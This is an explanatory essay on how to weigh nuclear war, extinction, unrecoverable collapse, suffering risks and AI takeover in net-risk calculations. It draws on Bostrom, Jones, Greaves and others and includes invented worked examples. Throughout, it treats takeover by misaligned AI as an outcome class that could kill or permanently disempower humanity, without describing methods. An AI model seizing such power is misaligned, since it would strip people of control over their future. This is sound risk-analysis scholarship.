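# Weighing recoverable catastrophes, human extinction and AI takeover against each other

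## The outcomes being compared and how a net-risk calculation works

Researchers who study disasters that could affect all of humanity usually count advanced artificial intelligence among the possible causes, alongside nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. AI is the only one of these that might also help prevent the others. A system far more capable than any human scientist or diplomat could perhaps design vaccines against new pathogens or help rival states out of a crisis. Because AI adds one risk and may lower several others, some people conclude that one should do a net-risk calculation, which compares the total risk with AI to the total risk without it, rather than consider the danger of AI alone.

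The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and going without it are both dangerous. Without it, people keep dying of disease and old age, and humanity stays exposed to other threats that seem likely to grow. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease carries a small risk every day, and those risks add up. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, similarly criticize much earlier work on risky technology for treating a halt in development as perfectly safe. They point out that if any dangerous technology already exists, further development can also reduce risk.

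It is far from certain that AI would lower the other risks. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) lists ways in which it could raise the risk of nuclear war: deepfakes could deceive leaders in a crisis, and automation in early-warning and command systems could speed up a mistaken launch. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt to calculate net risk from survey answers, found that faster AI progress could easily reduce exposure to the most extreme catastrophes. But changing a few parameters that are very hard to estimate could reverse this result.

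Most of the public argument is about probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. Where optimists and pessimists clashed over existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and only 11% concerned values. But a net-risk calculation also needs a judgement of how bad each outcome would be. One guest judged that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a biological disaster, because the AI might go on to do something interesting with the universe. People who disagree about that will calculate different net risks even if they agree on every probability.

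### Five outcomes and three questions

Three questions distinguish the main outcomes: who dies, whether survivors can reverse the loss, and who controls the future afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use similar criteria (biological survival, the capacity to sustain or rebuild civilisation, and human agency) and argue that the number of deaths does not measure all three. For example, a disaster could kill an enormous number of people and still leave the survivors able to recover, and a large, healthy population could permanently lose its influence over the future.

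| Outcome | Who dies | Can survivors reverse the loss? | Who controls the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | Possibly billions | Yes, apart from the deaths | Humans |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Probably a large share of humanity | No | Humans, with very limited means |
| Extinction | Everyone | No | Nobody of human origin |
| AI takeover | Anyone from nobody to everyone | Probably not | Misaligned AI |
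| Suffering risk | Possibly nobody | Depends on the case | Humans, AI or others |

A recoverable catastrophe may kill billions but leaves survivors able to rebuild an advanced civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls an event "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population, and gives nuclear war as a possible future example. Classing nuclear war as recoverable assumes that survivors could probably rebuild, though after some nuclear wars they might not be able to.

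After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but advanced civilisation never returns. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, described one version to the interviewer Andy Fitch, in which a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. To the people living through it, an unrecoverable collapse could look much like a slow recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to rebuild by some date does not prove that rebuilding is impossible. A commenter on MichaelA (2020), *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, pointed out that "unrecoverable" could mean either that nobody could ever rebuild a global economy or merely that people never do. The second is presumably likelier. The definition here covers both, so any probability given for unrecoverable collapse should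 include both.

Extinction means the death of all humans, with no successor of human origin. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) compares extinctions by the suffering involved, whether people consented, whether anyone planned the outcome and had a legitimate claim to decide it, and whether it is reversible. By these criteria, an accidental extermination by misaligned AI and a war between democracies are almost the same, since both involve great suffering and no consent. The comparison leaves out what exists after humanity ends, which could differ greatly between the two.

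AI takeover is the seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what its developers or humanity intended. The answer to the third question defines this outcome, whatever the death toll. A takeover might kill everyone or leave most people alive under a system they cannot challenge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction, judging that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass surveillance, but that permanent disempowerment by AI is a greater and less reversible danger. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, a definition that Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, traces to a 2022 act of Congress. This definition would exclude a takeover with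 survivors, even if they had almost no say in what happened to them.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far. It can overlap with the other classes. MichaelA describes a stable world dictatorship that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for generations, which could happen without an AI takeover or a sudden rise in deaths. In another example, an AI causes human extinction and then runs vast numbers of simulations that contain sentient beings.

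If AI seizes power and kills every human, the result is both an extinction and a takeover, so simply adding the two probabilities would count it twice. The calculation therefore has to put each possible future in exactly one class. Below, a takeover that kills everyone counts as a takeover, and "extinction" means human extinction from any other cause.

### Background risk and transition risk

The risks on the two paths also accumulate differently over time. Background risk is the yearly risk of catastrophe from sources other than advanced AI. Much of the literature calls it state risk, because it comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition. Transition risk, or step risk, is humanity's one-off risk from first building or deploying advanced AI. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid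 impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects asteroids. A transition risk does not generally grow with the length of the transition.

Even a small background risk adds up over long periods. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* in every year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a historical example in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of the same paper. The world of 1924 may have been safer in any one year than the world of 2024, but a humanity sent back to 1924 would have to live through the century's nuclear standoffs again. If humanity were sent back often enough, disaster would presumably come.

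So a fair comparison includes the background risk that builds up on the path without AI. For the path with AI, it includes the transition risk plus whatever background risk remains afterwards, which could be lower or, if the worries about nuclear command systems are right, higher. The simple version here compares two fixed paths over the same period. Timing models address the separate question of how long to wait before taking the transition risk.

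### The formula

For each path, list the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them happens. Give each outcome *i* a probability *p* and a loss weight *w*, which states how bad the outcome is on the chosen scale, as a fraction of the loss from extinction with no successor. Then

expected loss = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*w*ₙ

Extinction has a weight of 1 by definition, and a future without any of the listed catastrophes has a weight of 0. Weights can exceed 1, because a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. The net risk of building advanced AI is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it, so a negative result favours building it.

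A calculation that only adds up probabilities still assigns weights, 1 to every outcome on the list and 0 to everything else. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, measures total risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. It takes its inputs from Ord, who put the risk this century at about 10% for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The nuclear figure covers only wars that permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so a war that killed three billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would add nothing to the total.

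Other work makes similar simplifications, usually openly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (in the 2024 version) treat extinction and any "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare" as a single event. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which trades background risk against transition risk, sets suffering risks aside and assumes that no good outcome is much better than another. Ord's total for the century, which *Critical review of The Precipice* reports as one in six with about ten percentage points from AI, combines extinction, permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. Grouping outcomes this way does little harm when all of them are close to a total loss, but it seems much less safe when one path consists mostly of wars that people survive and the other carries a risk of takeover.

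### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Their purpose is to show how the calculation behaves, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

| Outcome | Chance without advanced AI | Chance with advanced AI | Deaths | Long-term value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 5% | 3 billion | 2% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.5% | 8 billion | 100% |
| AI takeover | 0% | 4% | 4 billion | 90% |
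| None of these | 89% | 90.5% | 0 | 0% |

In this example, the world has 8 billion people, and AI halves both older risks but adds a 4% chance of takeover. Long-term value means the total value of everything that happens from now on because humanity exists. Some entries are averages over very different cases. Four billion deaths in a takeover could mean that half of humanity dies for certain, or that there is a 50% chance everyone dies and a 50% chance nobody does. A 2% loss of long-term value from nuclear war could mean a small permanent setback, or a 2% chance that the survivors never rebuild.

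Adding up the probabilities favours AI, since the chance of some catastrophe falls from 11% to 9.5%.

AI also reduces the total risk when it is measured in expected deaths, but only slightly. Without AI, the war contributes 10% of 3 billion, or 300 million expected deaths, and extinction contributes 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million, for a total of 380 million. With AI, the war contributes 150 million, extinction 40 million and takeover 160 million, for a total of 350 million. The two totals would be equal if a takeover killed 4.75 billion people on average instead of 4 billion.

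Measuring the loss by long-term value instead of deaths reverses the result. Without AI the expected loss is 1.2%, with 0.2% from war and 1% from extinction. With AI it is 4.2%, with 0.1% from war, 0.5% from extinction and 3.6% from takeover. The probabilities are the same as before, but the weights are different. The main change is that the weight of a nuclear war relative to extinction falls from three eighths to a fiftieth. The weight of a takeover also rises, from a half to nine tenths.

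One can also ask how bad a takeover would have to be for the two paths to tie. Write *w*ₙ for the weight of nuclear war and *w*ₜ for the weight of takeover. AI lowers the chance of war by 5 percentage points and the chance of extinction by 0.5, and adds 4 points of takeover, so the paths tie when

4*w*ₜ = 5*w*ₙ + 0.5

With *w*ₙ at 2%, the break-even value of *w*ₜ is 15%, so the AI path is better on this measure too only if a takeover would destroy less than 15% of long-term value. If *w*ₜ stays at 90%, the probability of takeover would have to fall from the example's 4% to about 0.7% for the AI path to break even.

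Most of the drop in probability comes from nuclear war, but the lower chance of extinction accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 percentage points of long-term value that AI saves here, and the lower chance of war for only 0.1. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future and defends AI mainly as a way to prevent nuclear war therefore has to argue that the war would do far more lasting damage than 2%. With takeover at 90%, the war would have to destroy 62% of long-term value for the paths to tie. It could plausibly do more damage than its direct effects suggest, since it might leave the world less able to handle later threats. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. Because the outcomes in the table exclude one another, any such later damage has to be included in the weight for the war.

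The example counts only losses. A fuller calculation would also include cured diseases and longer lives, which make up much of Bostrom's argument, and a future that goes well and that AI makes even better. For the losses alone, the result depends on the 2%, the 90% and the choice between measuring in deaths and measuring in long-term value. The remaining sections discuss where such weights could come from and how much confidence they deserve.

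## Counting deaths, life-years and willingness to pay

The simplest way to weigh a catastrophe is to count deaths. In the worked example, this gives the war a loss weight of three eighths and the takeover one half. Health economists and government agencies usually go further and ask how many years of life people would lose, how good those years would have been, or how much people would pay to avoid the risk. All of these measures centre on people who are alive now.

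The life-years lost in a death are the years the person would otherwise have lived. Bostrom puts the world average at about 40, roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). That makes the loss 120 billion life-years for the war, 160 billion for the takeover and 320 billion for extinction. The weights are the same as before because this assumes that the dead are a cross-section of humanity. If the war mostly killed older people with 20 years left, its weight would fall by half.

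A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. Counting QALYs includes harm to survivors as well as deaths. Suppose the war's 5 billion survivors have 70% of their former quality of life. They lose 60 billion QALYs in total, which makes the war worse than a takeover whose survivors live as well as before. If quality of life falls only for the takeover's survivors, the takeover remains worse than the war, by a wider margin.

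The last measure is money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, report that $11.8 million was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies estimate such figures from surveys or from behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

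| Measure | Nuclear war | AI takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Life-years lost | 120 billion | 160 billion | 320 billion |
| QALYs lost if war survivors live at 70% quality and takeover survivors as before | 180 billion | 160 billion | 320 billion |
| QALYs lost if takeover survivors live at 50% quality and war survivors as before | 120 billion | 240 billion | 320 billion |
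| Cost at $11.8 million per death | $35 quadrillion | $47 quadrillion | $94 quadrillion |

Extinction is worst in every row, but never more than about three times as bad as the war. Whether the war or takeover ranks worse depends on how the survivors live. The assumptions in the fourth row are enough to reverse the result of the worked example, where counting deaths slightly favoured building AI.

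The dollar totals are hard to take literally, because they are extrapolated from what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and nobody could pay $94 quadrillion. Richer people also pay more for safety, so using each country's own figures would make a war between rich countries count as worse than an equally deadly war between poor ones. Dollar values work much better for their usual purpose of deciding whether a policy that slightly lowers a risk is worth its cost.

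### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. If everyone is equally likely to die in such a catastrophe, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

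They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of a population of under 9 billion, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths. Preventing them is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per death, the low end of the official range. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already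 alive.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction, which raises the benefits to more than five times the cost. Also using the main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate raises them to more than 20 times the cost.

The size of the risk reduction is the weakest number in the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining all the ways the world might be, given current evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible but is hard to check. The estimate could be somewhat too high without changing the result, since even on the cautious assumptions the benefits exceed the cost if the package lowers the risk by a little over 0.06 percentage points. The result also depends on the dollar value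 placed on a year of life. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US analysts often cite for medical treatments, the full package would cost more than its benefits are worth unless it lowered the risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

None of this requires concern for future generations, which Shulman and Thornley consider an advantage. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and in a democracy it would soon lose their support.

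Their argument does not settle whether to build advanced AI, but it shows that governments could reduce some background risk without it. Part of the benefit that people credit to AI may therefore be available more cheaply and safely. But the package would not replace an AI that halved the other risks. Even a cut of 0.5 points would remove only about a quarter of the decade's total risk, and more than half of that total comes from AI.

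### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

Bostrom applies the life-year measure to the decision to launch superintelligence, and counts the gains as well as the losses. The main gain is medical. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, and people would live for around 1,400 more years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

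(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Quality weights would also matter more in that case, since making life twice as good would raise the limit from 33% to 67%, but would raise the 97% limit only to about 99%.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a downside, because about 2.5% of people die each year in his model. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. His formulas give the following results, where each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

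| Assumptions | Best time to launch | Chance that everyone dies at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | After 9 years | 32% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | After 15 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | After 6 years | 37% |
| Extra years matter less the more one already has | After 9 years | 31% |

In the first row, waiting stops being worthwhile after nine years because another year of research would lower the risk by only about 1.6 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year. Most of them would otherwise have lived to benefit. If the risk had started at 20% instead of 50%, launching immediately would be best.

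Discounting favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. A better life after launch favours hurrying, but with these numbers, no improvement in quality, however large, would justify an immediate launch at a risk above 52%. Diminishing returns to extra years make people more cautious, because a person who values the next decade more than a decade in the year 3000 has more to lose from an early death. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies of how people trade off years of life, and finds it fairly mild.

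In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study that system directly. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Effective anti-aging treatments that did not depend on superintelligence would justify much longer delays, because fewer people would die waiting.

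Two of Bostrom's choices about scope strongly affect the comparison of outcomes. He models failure as the death of everyone, so a failed launch always has a weight of 1. He notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave survivors, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment, perhaps to 100%, but only if the survivors' lives were worth living. He also considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis, which would include all possible future generations, for later work. The 97% is therefore the highest tolerable risk of universal death for people who care only about their life expectancy.

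### Who takes the risk and who gains

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for moving fast while disowning the policy that seems to follow from it. Häggström also argues that the calculation ignores what existing people want. Many of them care whether humanity continues, and he thinks most would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a step, but nobody has asked them, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

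Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those alive today. He expects it to roughly cancel out, since some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and some grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. In response to similar criticism, he has said that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance as a complete view, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the results cannot serve as policy advice until someone works out the other parts. Bostrom also writes in the paper that his analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

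Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the 97% to be the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, even though the average life expectancy is the same as in the original gamble. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer this plan to the gamble, because it is certain to leave survivors who can have children and rebuild. If the plan is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

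Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the outcomes match. And a plan that kills some people so that others can live for centuries produces extreme inequality, which many people object to even when everyone had the same chance of surviving. These replies give good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the original problem remains, because the calculation does not count the absence of any survivors as a loss in itself. The more elaborate models have the same gap, and as the table shows, launching can still come out as the better choice under them at a risk of 30% or more.

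The averages are also based on everyone receiving the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived another 40 years as before, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But nine tenths of humanity would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

Even if the benefits reach everyone, some people have more reason to hurry than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, while the young and comfortable would do better to wait for a safer launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner. But someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about 70 would give priority to the young and wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view because extra years are unappealing today mainly due to poor health, which superintelligence would presumably cure.

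### Why economists tolerate such different risks

Economists have also asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) shows that the answer depends heavily on curvature, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but with a curvature of 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling however much people consume.

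The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), gives a simple example in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at around $250,000 for the average American, whose yearly consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is currently worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and when it reaches ten they should stop using AI.

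How long that takes depends on the curvature. With log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With a curvature of 3, they should accept only a 2% risk. Jones (2025) presents the same contrast as a one-time gamble, where the acceptable risk falls from 33% to about 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all at any of these curvatures.

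This caution follows from the ceiling on well-being. With a curvature of 2, an average American's well-being is already six sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds a much larger gap. It compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% a year under AI that might immediately kill everyone. At a discount rate of 3%, the tolerable risk of extinction is about 45% with log utility but only about 1 in 100,000 with a utility curvature of 2.

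This last figure is far below Jones's 4%, apparently because of a technical assumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. People that rich are already so close to the ceiling that growth can barely benefit them. If people today consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 1%. That is still far below 45%, so curvature clearly matters, but the 1 in 100,000 figure deserves little weight.

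Even with log utility, Growiec and Prettner find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less severe than it sounds because consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so people would be back at their starting level in about seven years.

They also consider the possibility that AI would reduce other extinction risks, which would make it more attractive under any of their assumptions. They doubt this would change the result, because they judge the risk from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk AI could remove.

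Bostrom's limit is 97% while Jones's is often a few percent, mostly because they differ in what they expect successful AI to provide. More consumption is worth little to someone who already has plenty, but more years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Jones himself finds that if AI greatly reduced mortality, large risks would be acceptable even in his more cautious models. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much AI would improve medicine, and someone who doubts that it would extend life by centuries has little reason to accept a limit anywhere near Bostrom's.

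### What these measures leave out

A war that kills 4 billion people and a takeover that kills 4 billion have the same weight on all of these measures if the survivors live equally long and equally well. The survivors of the war might rebuild within a few generations, while the takeover might last forever, but that difference counts only to the extent that people alive today live to experience it.

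If a successful launch of superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, a takeover that kills half of humanity and leaves the rest with an ordinary 40 years would destroy almost 99% of the life-years available after a successful launch. Compared with a world that never builds superintelligence, the same takeover would destroy 50%. Someone who counts only life-years therefore still has to decide which future to measure the loss against.

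Counts of deaths and life-years leave out future people. If everyone became infertile tomorrow and then lived out a long and comfortable life, humanity would disappear without any early deaths or lost life-years. Whether that would be a loss is a question for population ethics. Willingness to pay can capture some of the value of humanity's survival, because living people may be prepared to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. But this makes the value of the future depend on how much the present generation cares about it.

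The models also leave out fates worse than death. Bostrom gives life a positive quality weight before and after the launch, and treats every failure as death. Jones sets the value of death at zero and considers only lives better than death, as do Growiec and Prettner. QALYs could include fates worse than death if the scale allowed negative weights. If the 4 billion survivors of a takeover spent 40 years at a quality of −1, as bad as a healthy year is good, the loss would be 480 billion QALYs, one and a half times the loss from extinction.

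## Measuring catastrophes by the share of long-term value lost

Measures that count only people alive today barely distinguish between a permanent takeover and a war from which humanity recovers within a few generations. Many philosophers therefore measure a catastrophe by how much of humanity's long-term value it destroys. Extinction with no successor destroys all of it, while other outcomes usually destroy a fraction. The losses from a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, two cases Derek Parfit made famous, can differ by almost the entire value of the long-term future.

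The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes anything that would happen anyway, such as the happy lives of distant aliens. It is also a difference between two futures, so nobody has to decide which future has zero value. The loss weight of an outcome is then

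*w* = (value without a catastrophe − value after the outcome) / (value without a catastrophe − value after extinction)

If a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 units more than extinction, and the future after a nuclear war is worth 98 units more, the war has a weight of 2%.

The scale doesn't work if humanity's future would be bad overall, because extinction would then be an improvement. Greaves accepts that extinction is a useful benchmark only if early extinction would be extremely bad. Totalism usually implies that it would be, but it is less clear whether a person-affecting view does.

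### "Astronomical Waste" and Maxipok

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is an early and influential argument for giving extinction such a large weight. In it, he advises totalist utilitarians who judge gambles by their average outcome to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in MacAskill and Assadi, *Beyond Existential Risk*, 2026). He also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

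The argument depends on how much the future could contain. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls this misleading because even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years requires the risk of extinction to stay below about two in a million per century.

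Maxipok in effect rounds every loss weight to 1 or 0. In the worked example, the total existential risk therefore depends on what the war's 2% means, though it is higher with AI in either case. If the 2% is the chance that survivors never rebuild, then 2% of wars are existential catastrophes, and the total is 1.2% without AI and 4.6% with it. If every war instead causes a small permanent setback, no war counts as an existential catastrophe, and the totals are 1% and 4.5%.

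### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Applying Maxipok requires knowing which outcomes are existential catastrophes. Greaves compares definitions based on extinction, value actually lost, expected value and potential.

The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe counts only extinction. Greaves refines this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, because humanity will die out eventually and descendants of another species could carry on much of what matters. But even the refined definition excludes outcomes that could be nearly as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level forever, or a permanent world dictatorship under which most people's lives are miserable.

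A broader definition counts any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of future value, but people may not know at the time whether an event qualifies. Suppose a dictator uses AI to take over the world, and the regime looks permanent. If it collapses after ten years and humanity recovers, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. A seemingly harmless act can also qualify. Helping someone cross the road slightly changes the timing of later events, and so could change which children people have. If one of those children became a permanent dictator, helping the person cross would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong, since it does not imply that anyone should have acted differently.

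Defining existential catastrophe by expected value avoids both results. An event then counts only if it lowers the probability-weighted average value of the future by a large fraction. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90% but also considers 50% reasonable. A dictatorship that looks permanent qualifies when it takes power, even if it later collapses, and the road crossing does not.

Expected value can fall because an event does damage or because people learn bad news. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only the dictator's inner circle knows this and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If people discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, but the takeover, not the discovery, would have done the damage. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause, and not merely what people would believe after learning of it.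 Similarly, discovering that an AI system is misaligned is bad news about the future, but the discovery itself does no harm and might help prevent it.

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's *potential*. If this means the best future that is still possible, then humanity oddly keeps its potential under a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling, even though nearly all the expected value is gone. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. But a lasting dictatorship is bad largely because people will not act that way. Greaves concludes that the best notion of potential is equivalent to expected value.

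| Event | Extinction? | Large loss of value in fact? | Large loss of expected value? | Best possible future lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War whose survivors clearly can never rebuild | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship that looks permanent but soon collapses | No | No | Yes | No |
| Road crossing that unforeseeably leads to a permanent dictatorship | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dictatorship that had a 1% chance of falling but lasts | No | Yes | Yes | No |

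Expected value is also the best fit for a net-risk calculation, which has to use what people know when they decide. If a permanent dictatorship would destroy 90% of future value, one with a 1% chance of collapsing and allowing a full recovery has an expected loss of 89.1%. The calculation can use that number without a threshold. The takeover in the worked example counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but narrowly misses if the loss has to exceed 90%, even though it is equally bad in both cases.

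Greaves also considers requiring the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, something that was over within decades could count as an existential catastrophe. For example, a sadist might create so many tortured people this century that their suffering outweighed everything good after 2200, even if life then returned to normal.

### Futures between the worst and the best

Maxipok ignores all differences between futures that avoid existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that these differences can matter as much as the catastrophes do. They compare an action with a baseline in which one simply wastes the money or time. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline and *K*₀ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if one takes the action. If the value after a catastrophe is set to zero, the action changes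 expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part, called existential impact, comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The rest, called trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if humanity survives.

Their main example is a future in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. With *K*₀ set to 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Expected value falls from 99 to 95, but under Maxipok the government should still be created, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.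 The government would be worth creating if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%, or if it reduced later value by less than 1%.

Trajectory impact could easily change the result of the worked example, where AI increases the expected loss by 3 percentage points. If AI also made the futures without a catastrophe 3.3% better, the two paths would be equally good. If it made them 3.3% worse, perhaps by helping bad governments stay in power, AI's disadvantage would double.

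Maxipok would still be good advice if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and if no action could change that. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

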